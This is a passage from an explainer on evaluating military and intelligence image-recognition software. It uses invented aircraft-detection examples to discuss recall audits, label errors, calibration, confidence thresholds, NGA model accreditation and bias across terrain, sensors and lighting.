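All 288 detections are on the screen, but the ten missed aircraft are somewhere among 9,712 unmarked tiles. When Whitworth was NGA's director, the threats that he or his analysts might miss kept him awake, according to Defense One.

Real imagery collections are too large for analysts to search in full. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a 2022 estimate from the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar. He estimated that one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

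The alternative, auditing a random sample of the unmarked tiles, works worse than most people expect. If a team checks 300 of the 9,712 tiles, each missed aircraft has a 3.1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is about 0.969^10, or 73%. In that case, even a careful audit finds no missed aircraft, and the team may well report that the software misses nothing.

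If the audit does find a missed aircraft, the estimate is not much better. One aircraft in 300 tiles scales up to about 32 in 9,712, which would put recall at 90 out of 122, or 74%. The audit can only produce an estimate of 100%, 74% or something lower, so it can't produce the correct figure of 90%. The team would have to check about 2,500 tiles to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed aircraft.

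A better plan is to check a larger share of the tiles where aircraft could be. Suppose that 800 of the unmarked tiles show runways, parking areas or other large paved surfaces, and that these tiles contain nine of the ten missed aircraft. The team checks 250 of them and 50 of the remaining 8,912. This is still 300 tiles in total, but the chance of finding no missed aircraft falls from 73% to about 3%. On average, the team will find about three. Because it checked one in every 3.2 paved tiles, each aircraft found there represents 3.2 missed aircraft, so three finds give an estimate of about ten on the paved tiles.

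The team has to keep track of those sampling rates. If it pools the 300 tiles and scales up as though they were a random sample, it will estimate 97 missed aircraft from three finds. The 50 tiles from everywhere else are too few for the team to learn much about the tenth aircraft, which might be standing on a stretch of motorway because its owner expected analysts to look at airfields.

The agency can also measure recall on aircraft it already knows about. It collects times and places where another source, such as flight records or analysts' reports that predate the software, shows a transport aircraft on the ground. Then it checks how many of those aircraft the software marked. Fifty known aircraft give a far better estimate of recall than 300 random tiles, and nobody has to look at empty fields. But this method probably overestimates recall, because the known aircraft may be easier to detect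 than the rest. Those in flight records were probably not hidden, and those in old analysts' reports were by definition visible to a person.

### How large a sample is enough

Even if software gets 50 out of 50 test cases right, its error rate could still be near 6%. This figure comes from the rule of three: after $n$ random cases with no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level.

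The rule is based on the error rate at which a perfect run becomes unlikely. With an error rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that errors are rarer than 1%, a tester needs about 300 cases with no errors.

The random audit found no aircraft in 300 unmarked tiles. By this rule, up to 1% of all unmarked tiles could still contain aircraft, which would mean 97 missed aircraft and a recall of 48%. An accurate report of the audit would therefore give recall as probably between 48% and 100%.

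The rule no longer applies once the sample contains errors, so the tester needs an ordinary confidence interval. If the software marks 45 of 50 known aircraft, its estimated recall is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. A rival product that marks 43 of the same 50 has not been shown to be worse.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty aircraft at one airfield on one morning share the same light, weather and camera, so the software may label them all correctly or all incorrectly for the same reason. They provide much less evidence about its accuracy at other airfields than fifty aircraft from fifty places would. An agency that wants to compare regions or sensors also needs an adequate sample from each.

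### Errors in the ground truth

The counts so far are based on the assumption that the human labels are correct. An experiment by Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues shows how people make labelling errors. They asked 24 geoinformatics students to find and outline small solar panels in aerial photographs of the northern Negev in Israel, where many Bedouin households have no connection to the electricity grid. Each pixel covered 15 centimetres of ground. Six of the students had worked on professional labelling projects, for 22 months on average.

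To make the answer key, one expert labelled the images and a second person checked the result. Four more experts who knew the area then reviewed it, and the researchers accepted the key only when all of them agreed.

The students overlooked real panels more often than they marked things that were not panels, so precision was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than recall in every arrangement the researchers tried. The researchers' explanation is that people are cautious and mark an object only when they feel sure of it. The students also marked more things wrongly when panels were scarce. Precision was about 4 points lower in a photograph with panels spread over 4 square kilometres than in one with the same number packed into 0.15 square kilometres.

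Some students worked in teams of three. In some teams, the members labelled separately and then took a majority vote; in others, one student labelled and the other two reviewed the result in turn. Teams had a precision 3.5 points higher than individuals, but there was no significant difference in recall. Experience made no significant difference, although with only six experienced students the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

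A majority vote is a poor way to catch objects that are hard to see. Suppose an aircraft under netting is so faint that each labeller has a 40% chance of spotting it. At least two out of three labellers will spot it 35% of the time, which is slightly worse than one person working alone. At least one of the three will spot it 78% of the time. For a test set, it makes sense to keep every mark that anyone made and have a senior analyst decide on the doubtful ones.

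The participants were students looking for solar panels, and professional analysts looking for aircraft may do better. But nobody was hiding the panels, and the sparser photograph held as many as the dense one. A search in which 99 out of 100 tiles are empty is more tedious than searching either photograph.

When labellers overlook objects, the effect on the software's score depends on which objects they miss. Suppose the labellers in the invented case miss ten of the 100 aircraft.

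If the labellers miss aircraft independently of the software, they will have labelled about 81 of the 90 aircraft that it found. The other nine count as false alarms, although the software was right. The software's measured precision drops from 31% to 28%, and its measured recall stays at 90%. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues cite earlier simulations of this kind, in which faulty reference labels made a model look worse than it was.

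If the labellers miss the same ten aircraft as the software, the answer key contains only 90 aircraft, and the software's measured recall is 100% because it found all of them. This is the more dangerous case and probably the more realistic one, since snow, shadow and camouflage make aircraft hard for both people and software to detect.

Testers often send every disagreement between software and labellers to a senior analyst. This review corrects the nine detections wrongly counted as false alarms, since all nine are disagreements, but it does not cover aircraft that both the software and the labellers missed. Finding those takes other evidence, such as a sharper image of the same place, data from a different sensor or a record of what landed there.

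### Published figures, 2021 to 2026

Very few accuracy figures for military image recognition are public, and the best known are now old. The first dates from December 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition tool. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the tool first received data from a sensor looking at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. It was right perhaps 25% of the time but "confident" that it was right 90% of the time, which worried Simpson more than the errors.

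Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account does not show which of them caused the drop. It also does not define "accurate", so the 25% could be precision, recall or something else. It does show that a good result on one kind of imagery can be almost no guide to performance on another.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The figures don't include a false alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many wrong detections came with the right ones.

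The figures also don't show that the corps was better off without the software. If both measure recall, an analyst with time for 1,000 of the 10,000 tiles would find about eight of the 100 aircraft, while software that checked every tile at 60% recall would mark 60. People were better at judging the images they looked at, but that is only part of the task when nobody looks at most of the images. Manson says that Maven's algorithms began to pick out people in drone video whom human screeners had not seen.

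The software has changed since then, but the newer statements about its performance don't include percentages. On its AI page, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency lists among Maven's achievements improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it doesn't specify the humans, objects or imagery involved. If the humans were like those in the 2024 comparison, a model that matched them would still be wrong about one time in six. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has by all accounts "improved dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, and that analysts still have to validate its labels.

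Part of the reason may be what officials choose to track. In the 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth said that everyone wants a report card on the agency's AI, and that the best measure of the year was how quickly the agency ran its models on new images. Speed is much easier to measure than recall because it doesn't require ground truth.

Manson's reporting is less flattering. In the first weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, she says, the algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, and American staff had companies retrain them overnight. Later, developers tried to move Maven's algorithms from satellite imagery onto drones, using a large collection of images of Chinese ships. The adapted algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson concludes that automatic target recognition on these drones has not succeeded. Some of the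 obstacles she describes, such as late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, have little to do with accuracy. In Bateman and Manson, she asks for concrete public examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable, and of when commanders decided not to rely on one.

### NGA's accreditation of models

The nearest thing to an official standard is an NGA programme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), which Whitworth announced as a pilot in August 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), the programme aimed to create a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable such models are.

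In its launch statement, NGA (2024) says that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This is useful because a developer who tests on crowded images, or lets labellers see the software's boxes, will produce an inflated score without meaning to. Going by this description, though, a model with modest recall could still pass if its developer had measured the recall properly.

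Whitworth said in a speech covered by MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* that the programme had formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card by 2025. A model card is a short document that usually sets out a model's purpose, training data and test results. NGA had by then accredited two models, one from Maven and one from another intelligence agency, and invited others to apply.

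NGA then took the programme to industry. In May 2026 Markham told the annual GEOINT Symposium that the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models itself. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that NGA was inviting companies to put their computer vision models through a 90-day accreditation process. The campaign was to run until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

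Companies have a commercial reason to take part. SpaceNews notes that companies with accredited models could have an advantage in competing for contracts, because buyers would regard the models as vetted for operational use. None of these accounts specifies a pass mark, a minimum recall or the imagery used to test the models.

Even with a strict pass mark for accreditation, users would still need to check a model's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, because precision varies with the imagery and the threshold. For example, an accredited detector might have 90% recall and raise false alarms on 2% of empty tiles. At a busy base where one tile in ten holds a transport aircraft, 83% of its detections would be correct. Across a region where one tile in a thousand does, 4% would be correct.

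## Testing confidence scores and choosing what to review

In the invented case, the detector marks 288 tiles, of which 90 contain a transport aircraft. An analyst with limited time would like to start with the most promising tiles and perhaps skip some. Confidence scores can guide that choice reliably only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the labels are right. For example, about 80% of labels scored around 0.8 should be correct. Training does not guarantee calibration. The confidence of the US Air Force's experimental targeting tool, for instance, far exceeded its accuracy.

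### Comparing scores with results

The tester takes past detections for which the agency has ground truth and sorts them into groups by score. The next step is to compare each group's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. Here is an invented test with 400 detections:

| Average score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
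| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

This detector is overconfident in all three groups. Testers usually combine the gaps into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which gives each group a weight in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - s_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $a_b$ is the share correct and $s_b$ is the average score. The table gives 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.05, or 0.0875.

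Some of that may be due to chance. With 80 correct out of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, so the overconfidence in the top group is real. In the bottom group, the range is 29% to 42%, which includes the average score of 0.40, so that gap may be due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would get an ECE of about 0.03 on a test of this size, because the formula counts chance gaps in either direction as errors.

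The "share correct" for a detector is its precision. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that an object the software missed has no confidence score, so it can't go into any of the groups. The detector in the table would have the same ECE whether it missed ten aircraft or a thousand.

### What the single number hides

The largest gap in the table is in the top group, where it is likely to do the most harm. An agency that skipped review for this group would expect 5 wrong labels in a hundred and get 20. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, suggests that users who want to avoid risk also look at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group and is 0.15 here.

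A group can also combine detections made in good and bad conditions. Suppose 80 of the 100 detections in the top group were on bare concrete and 72 of those were right, while the other 20 were on snow and eight were right. That makes 80 correct out of 100, as in the table, but a score of 0.95 corresponds to 90% accuracy on concrete and 40% on snow.

Counting many low-scoring candidates can lower the ECE. If the tester also counts 3,600 candidates with an average score of 0.02, and 2% of them are right, the ECE drops from 0.0875 to less than 0.009, even though the detections that analysts look at haven't changed. Anyone comparing two published ECEs therefore needs to know the lowest score that each test included.

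The ECE also depends on how the tester groups the detections. The bottom group might consist of 100 detections with an average confidence of 0.30, of which 40 were right, and 100 with an average of 0.50, of which 30 were right. The first half is underconfident and the second is overconfident, so their errors partly cancel, leaving the 0.05 gap in the table. Splitting the group into these halves raises the ECE to 0.1375.

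A low ECE doesn't mean that the scores are useful. Of the 400 detections in the table, 210 were right, so software that gave every detection a score of 0.525 would have an ECE of zero, but an analyst couldn't use the scores to decide which detections to check first. Real models can also give nearly uniform scores. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about photographs with an average confidence of 0.999 and got 55.6% right. Changing every score to 0.556 would fix the calibration but wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

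One safeguard is to also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result, where the result is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better. The software that always answers 0.525 gets 0.249. The detector in the table gets about 0.223, which is better despite its worse calibration, because its confidence scores help separate correct labels from wrong ones. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that grade text, treats the Brier score as a main result and ECE as a secondary check.

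All of these figures depend on what the tester counts as correct. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, used infrared drone images in which a person may be only 4 pixels wide and 12 high. At that size, a box that is two pixels off can fail the usual overlap rule. A more forgiving measure, based on the position and size of the boxes, accepted 83.8% of the detections that failed that rule.

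The researchers then trained a detector to bring its scores into line with the usual rule. Its calibration error rose from about 0.065 to 0.073 in medium-contrast images, and also rose in low- and high-contrast images. The training had taught the detector to give low scores to people it had found. An agency that wants 0.8 to mean "there is probably a person here" should test calibration with a rule that accepts a near hit.

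### Rescaling the scores

If the test shows consistent overconfidence, the agency can often correct the scores without retraining the network. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides every raw output by the same number, called the temperature, before the software applies softmax. With raw outputs of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 for transport aircraft, bomber and airliner, the top score is 0.79. Dividing the outputs by 2 gives 2.0, 1.25 and 0.5, and the scores become 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The order stays the same, so the label is still "transport aircraft".

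To find the temperature, an engineer takes labelled examples that the network did not train on and searches for the value that gives the lowest average loss, the measure also used in training. A temperature above 1 lowers the top scores and one below 1 raises them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which made the method popular, found that it was the simplest method available and often the most effective. It also found that changes that made networks more accurate could worsen their calibration, so a more accurate version of a detector needs a new calibration test.

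A single temperature can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. Suppose the detector in the table uses sigmoid scores. A temperature of about 2.1 lowers 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.60, which match the share of those detections that were correct. But a temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, so it also raises 0.40 to about 0.45, even though only 35% of those detections were correct. The ECE improves from 0.0875 to about 0.05, but the lowest scores become less accurate.

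Isotonic regression is more flexible because it learns a separate correction for each range of scores. Its only restriction is that a higher score can't get a lower probability. For this table, it would turn 0.95 into 0.80, 0.70 into 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.35. These corrections fit the 400 detections perfectly, including any chance variation, so the agency has to check them on other detections. Zhang and Su cite a test on everyday photographs in which isotonic regression produced a calibration error more than 7 points lower than that of a detector with calibration built into its training. In their own experiment, adding isotonic regression to their improved training reduced the error further.

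Both methods may move detections across the threshold. If the display still hides everything scored below 0.5, a temperature of 2 will remove some detections from the analyst's screen, so the agency has to set the threshold again after rescaling.

Neither method yields a probability that an unmarked area is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that ordinary detectors don't estimate this probability, so there is nothing to rescale. The researchers tried to derive it from two detectors' scores. For areas of one size, shifting the scores as well as stretching them cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002. When they applied the same correction to areas of other sizes, the results were about as bad as with no correction. An agency that wants a probability for each tile should therefore calibrate on whole tiles of the size it uses.

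### A set of possible labels

Conformal prediction takes a different approach: it returns a set of labels and promises that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, it can work like this:

1. Collect 99 labelled detections that the network did not train on.
2. For each one, note the score that the software gave to the true category, even if another category scored higher.
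3. Sort these scores and take the tenth lowest. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. For each new detection, list every category with a score of at least 0.15.

For the aircraft scored 0.79 as a transport, 0.18 as a bomber and 0.04 as an airliner, the analyst sees "transport aircraft or bomber". The method guarantees that at least 90% of such sets will contain the true category, however poor the network is, because a poor network will produce larger sets.

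This format helps an analyst because a set with two members shows which alternative to rule out. It would also have helped with the Il-76, whose score fell to 0.44 once the software's list also included "tanker". A threshold of 0.5 hides that detection, but a conformal set with a cut-off near 0.15 would show "transport aircraft or tanker".

But the 90% is an average over all detections. If 95% of the aircraft are transports and 5% are bombers, the sets could include the correct type for 94% of the transports and only 14% of the bombers, and the average would still be 90%. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses this by calculating a separate cut-off for each category. This requires enough labelled examples of every category, and the rare types that an agency most wants to recognise usually have the fewest.

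*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) extends the method to object outlines, returning several alternatives for each object. For vehicles, the target was for at least one of these to have an intersection over union above 0.84 with the true outline in 90% of cases. For farm fields, the target was an intersection over union above 0.70 in 80% of cases. The actual rates on the test images were close to both targets.

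A conformal set can contain only categories on the software's list, so a new type of aircraft will never appear in it under its own name. If all 99 examples were real aircraft, the guarantee also doesn't cover false alarms. For example, the analyst might see "transport aircraft or airliner" for a long white roof.

### When the region, sensor or base rate changes

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction are both calibrated on past detections and assume that new ones will be similar. *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that conformal prediction requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. An aircraft on snow is not exchangeable with 99 past detections of aircraft on concrete. If the software gives the true category a score below 0.15 for 40% of the aircraft on snow, then 40% of the prediction sets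 for those aircraft will omit the true category, but the display will still show an error rate of 10%.

A change in the base rate harms calibration as well as precision, even if every image looks the same as before. Suppose engineers calibrated the detector on tiles of which half contained an aircraft, and detections scored 0.80 were right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. In the invented search, only 1% of tiles contain an aircraft, which makes the odds 99 times lower. A detection scored 0.80 now has odds of about 0.04 to 1, so it is right only about 4% of the time. A detection scored 0.99 drops from odds of 99 to 1 to even odds, so it is right half the time.

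If the agency has a fair idea of the new base rate, it can make this correction by multiplying the odds. The correction does not work when the images themselves have changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats these as separate problems because each needs its own remedy and assumptions. The standard remedy for changed images gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new imagery, which is impossible if there are none, as when the new images show snow and the old examples do not.

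In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly calibration worsens as image quality drops. They tested 16 image-processing networks, half of them trained on overhead imagery, at naming the scene or land cover in four collections of images. On clear images, the networks averaged about 84% accuracy and had an ECE below 0.04. The researchers then added artificial cloud at five levels. At the middle level, average accuracy fell to 34% and the ECE was above 0.2 for every network but one. Nearly all the networks became overconfident. Simulated sensor noise did more harm than cloud, and motion blur did less.

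The networks trained on overhead imagery were no better calibrated than the others on clear images, and they became more overconfident than the others under cloud. The researchers tentatively suggest that this training rewards a network for ignoring disturbances in the image. Cloud then changes the network's internal description of a scene very little, so its confidence also changes little, even though the network has lost much of the information it needs to be right.

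Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each network on 400 clear images and found that it could not correct for the effect of cloud. Another method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Passing the least confident answers to a person did not solve the problem either, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence. The clouds were synthetic, and an agency can filter out completely overcast tiles before any detector runs. Partial cloud is harder to handle because analysts will still want to use the image.

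The networks' ranking by ECE on clear images had almost nothing to do with their ranking under cloud, so testing on clear images would not have shown which network to choose. The researchers found no calibration measure reported in the 152 papers they checked on models of this kind, so a buyer won't find the answer in the literature either.

Results from more specialised work are somewhat better. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compares models that combine ordinary images with radar. Several were still overconfident in cloudy areas, but the paper's own model stayed close to calibrated. *RiO-DETRv2* (2026), a detector that draws rotated boxes on aerial images, reduced its calibration error by factoring uncertainty about a box's angle into the confidence score.

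Models can be very well calibrated on familiar imagery. Benfenati, Rinaldi and Tommasino (2026), in *EarthJev*, trained a small vision-language model to answer multiple-choice questions about land cover in satellite images. The model takes its probabilities from the raw outputs for the answer letters instead of writing text. On 36,028 test questions, it was right 86% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006. Larger models that learned from the same questions were equally well calibrated when the researchers used the probabilities of their written answers. But the images came from ten European countries in 2017 and 2018, and nobody has tested the calibration in other regions or seasons. The small model's accuracy also fell to about 60% on yes-or-no questions of types it had not trained on, where guessing gives 50%.

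An agency therefore needs a separate calibration table, built from a few hundred labelled detections, for each combination of region, sensor and season that matters to it. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, likens publishing unchecked uncertainties to reporting accuracy without a test set. It also warns that when calibration is bad in some regions and good in others, rescaling may not be enough and the model may need retraining.

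### Confidence stated in words

When a vision-language model's answer includes a confidence level, the agency can test that number as it would a score. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for ten models that are now old. Most were overconfident, with an ECE above 0.25 on most tests. On a set of hard questions about images, GPT-4.1 was right 65% of the time and had an ECE of 0.32. The best of the ten, o3, which could work with the image as part of its reasoning, had an ECE of 0.05 on the same questions but 0.24 on a set of visual mathematics problems.

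Newer models still have this problem. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whether overhead images showed damaged buildings. Mentioning the place and date of a known disaster made the models report damage in many images where every building was intact. Their median confidence was 85 out of 100 for these false reports and 90 for correct reports of damage, so the scores were very little help in telling the two apart.

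The researchers tried withholding every report of damage with a stated confidence below 95. This reduced the extra false alarms from 14.5 percentage points to 4, but it also lowered the detection rate for real damage by 20.8 points and left about a quarter of the cases without an answer. A threshold can't separate true reports from false ones when both have nearly the same scores, and rescaling the scores wouldn't help because it would move both together.

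Training a model to give better confidence scores can reduce the ECE without making the scores depend on the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* examined a model trained this way, which had an ECE of 0.081. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning from it before it gave a score, its confidence rose on average. A model can learn roughly how often it is right on easy and hard questions and give that figure each time. This is enough for a low ECE, but an analyst wants to know whether a particular label is wrong.

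### Deriving the threshold from costs

Once the scores are calibrated, the agency can work out which tiles to send to an analyst. It first has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs 19 times as much. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that a tile contains a transport aircraft, and let a false alarm cost 1. Flagging the tile costs $1-p$ on average, because that is the chance of a false alarm. Leaving it unflagged costs $19p$. Flagging is cheaper when

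$$19p > 1-p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{20}$$

In general, the threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. The agency judged missing one aircraft to be as harmful as 19 false alarms, so its threshold is 1 in 20, the point at which it accepts 19 false alarms for each aircraft found.

The next table applies this to the 10,000 tiles, with invented but calibrated probabilities. The row for 0.05 matches the detector's 288 detections and 90 hits.

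| Flag tiles above | Tiles to review | Aircraft flagged | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 780 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 450 |
| 0.05 | 288 | 90 | 198 | 10 | 388 |
| 0.01 | 638 | 96 | 542 | 4 | 618 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

The total cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.05, as the formula predicts. In this example, a threshold of 0.50 leaves 40 aircraft unflagged and doubles the total cost, although it seems natural because it flags whatever is more likely than not to be an aircraft.

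The rule fails if the agency applies it to raw scores. *Fusing Multi- and Hyperspectral Satellite Data for Harmful Algal Bloom Monitoring* (2025) describes a system that maps harmful algae from space and states that the system's scores are uncalibrated. The scores can rank one pixel above another but can't yet support a threshold based on probability. Low thresholds also depend on the part of the scale that testers usually know least about. If 20 out of 400 labelled tiles with a certain score contain aircraft, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, so testers can't tell whether it is above or below the 5% line.

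### Workload and too many alarms

At 30 seconds a tile, one analyst needs about two and a half hours to review the 288 tiles. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 adds 350 tiles, which contain six more aircraft, and raises the review time to over five hours. If new imagery arrives every morning, the analyst may have to take the extra hours from another task, in which case a false alarm does more harm than the agency assumed.

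The formula also holds only if the analyst recognises every aircraft the software flags. If the analyst recognises only 80% of them, the average benefit of flagging an aircraft falls by 20%, and the best threshold rises slightly, from 0.05 to about 0.06. But recognition probably gets worse as false alarms increase. Suppose an analyst recognises 95% of the flagged aircraft when the higher threshold leaves 288 tiles to review, and 85% when the lower one leaves 638. The analyst then finds about 86 aircraft with the higher threshold and 82 with the lower one, even though the lower one flags six more aircraft. The 95% and 85% are invented, so an agency would have to measure its own rates.

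However, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found that people correct false alarms more easily than misses. This favours a fairly low threshold, as long as the number of alarms stays manageable.

Often the threshold depends on how many analysts the agency has, rather than on a deliberate choice. If they have time for only 150 tiles, they will review those with the highest probabilities, which in the invented case means everything above 0.20. By the formula, that threshold implies that a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, which nobody may have intended. Pierson says that US agencies have little doctrine for handling confidence scores, so the decision may fall to whoever configures the software. If someone works out the ratio and shows it to the people who rely on the search, those people can at least object or pay for more analysts.

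The harm of a miss relative to a false alarm can vary by object. If missing a mobile missile launcher is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for launchers is 0.01, even if the threshold for transport aircraft stays at 0.05.

A similar calculation shows when it makes sense to accept a label without review. Suppose that filing a wrong label is 50 times as bad as spending the time to check a label, and that a check always catches the error. Skipping the check is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is below 1 in 50, so the calibrated probability has to be above 0.98. In the calibration test, the top group had an average score of 0.95 but was right only 80% of the time, so under these assumptions an analyst should check every detection in it.

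## Finding bias in the software and its training data

In the invented case, the detector finds 90 of the 100 transport aircraft, but that figure doesn't show whether the ten misses are spread across different backgrounds or mostly on snow. To find out, the tester has to compare the results for each background.

### Splitting the test results

The procedure adds five steps to an ordinary accuracy test.

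1. Before looking at any results, list the conditions that might matter. Region, terrain, sensor, resolution and object type are the usual ones, and season and light often belong on the list too.
2. Record these conditions for every test tile. The metadata supplies most of them, but someone may have to look at the tile to see whether there is snow on the ground.
3. Run the software at one threshold for all groups, because the analysts will use one threshold.
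4. Report recall and false alarms for each group, with the number of aircraft and empty tiles behind each figure.
5. Open the tiles that the software got wrong and look for what they share.

Suppose the agency tests the detector on 500 tiles with an aircraft and 5,000 empty ones, and splits the results by what is on the ground:

| Ground | Aircraft | Found | Recall | 95% interval | Empty tiles | False alarms |
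|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 350 | 332 | 95% | 92–97% | 3,500 | 60 (1.7%) |
| Grass or dirt | 100 | 88 | 88% | 80–93% | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |
| Snow | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46–72% | 500 | 20 (4%) |
| All | 500 | 450 | 90% | 87–92% | 5,000 | 100 (2%) |

Only a tenth of the test aircraft stand on snow, so the poor result on snow barely lowers overall recall, which would be 93% without the snow tiles. At a northern airfield in winter, where perhaps four aircraft in five stand on snow, recall would be about 67%, well below the 90% the agency expects.

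The interval for snow is wide, but it lies entirely below the other two. With ten aircraft on snow instead of fifty, six hits would also give 60%, but the interval would run from 31% to 83%, which is nearly useless. Splitting the results by several conditions at once makes every group about this small. Five regions, four terrains and three sensors give 60 combinations, with about eight aircraft in each. It is better to split by one condition at a time and combine conditions only where something looks wrong.

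Some groups will score poorly by chance. If recall is actually 90% for every group and the tester makes 20 groups of 20 aircraft each, there is a 59% chance that at least one group scores 75% or lower. A surprising result therefore needs a second test on fresh tiles before anyone spends money on it.

Image conditions also tend to occur together. If the software does poorly on snow images and nearly all of them came from one satellite, the cause may be that satellite's sensor. Comparing the software's results on snow and bare ground in images from the same satellite would help identify the cause. The Air Force's test of its targeting tool did not settle this kind of question.

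The next step is to examine each error. Suppose that, of the 20 aircraft the software missed on snow, 12 had a candidate box that scored just below the threshold, five had no box, and three lay across the edge of a tile. A lower threshold for snow would recover the 12 but also cause more false alarms. Detecting the five would require new training images, and detecting the other three would require a wider overlap between tiles. An agency that skipped this step would probably have bought training images for all 20.

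### Uneven coverage of regions, seasons and sensors

Training images come from places where someone has collected sharp pictures and made them available. *EarthView* (2025), a large collection of satellite data, describes how uneven this coverage is. The Sentinel-2 satellites cover the whole planet every five days and anyone can use the images, but each pixel is at least 10 metres wide, so an Il-76 would be about five pixels across. Companies such as Maxar take images with 30-centimetre pixels on demand, but these cost more. New Zealand gives away aerial images that are sharper still. In some countries, cloudy seasons leave further gaps.

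Maven's early models are the best-known military case of biased training data. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, notes that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These models are old by now, and "success rate" could mean several things, but neither is likely to explain a drop that large.

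The newer *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of vehicle detector, each trained on three collections of aerial images. The US Army's research laboratory funded the work. All nine combinations were tested on 5,453 AI-generated scenes, sorted by type. All nine did worse than their own average on urban scenes, seven on industrial scenes and two on desert scenes. Any shortfall of more than one percentage point counted, so some of these weaknesses are slight. Two vision-language models proposed the boxes for the answer key and people only accepted or rejected them, so the key omits any vehicles that both models overlooked.

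Lighting can affect detection more than location does. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on finding missing people in drone and aerial photographs, using two collections of daylight images with artificial smoke, dust, rain, darkness and other effects added. On one collection, rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11%. Cutting the light to about 1/22 of its original level, roughly a dim dusk, reduced recall to zero for all three detectors on both collections. On 300 real night images, the software found 2 of 759 people.

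Testers also can't skip a condition just because it resembles another. Smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector's recall was 39% under one and 6% under the other. Vinaykumar and Kamasani are high-school students, and the whole test runs on one consumer graphics card, so cost is a weak reason for an agency not to run a similar test.

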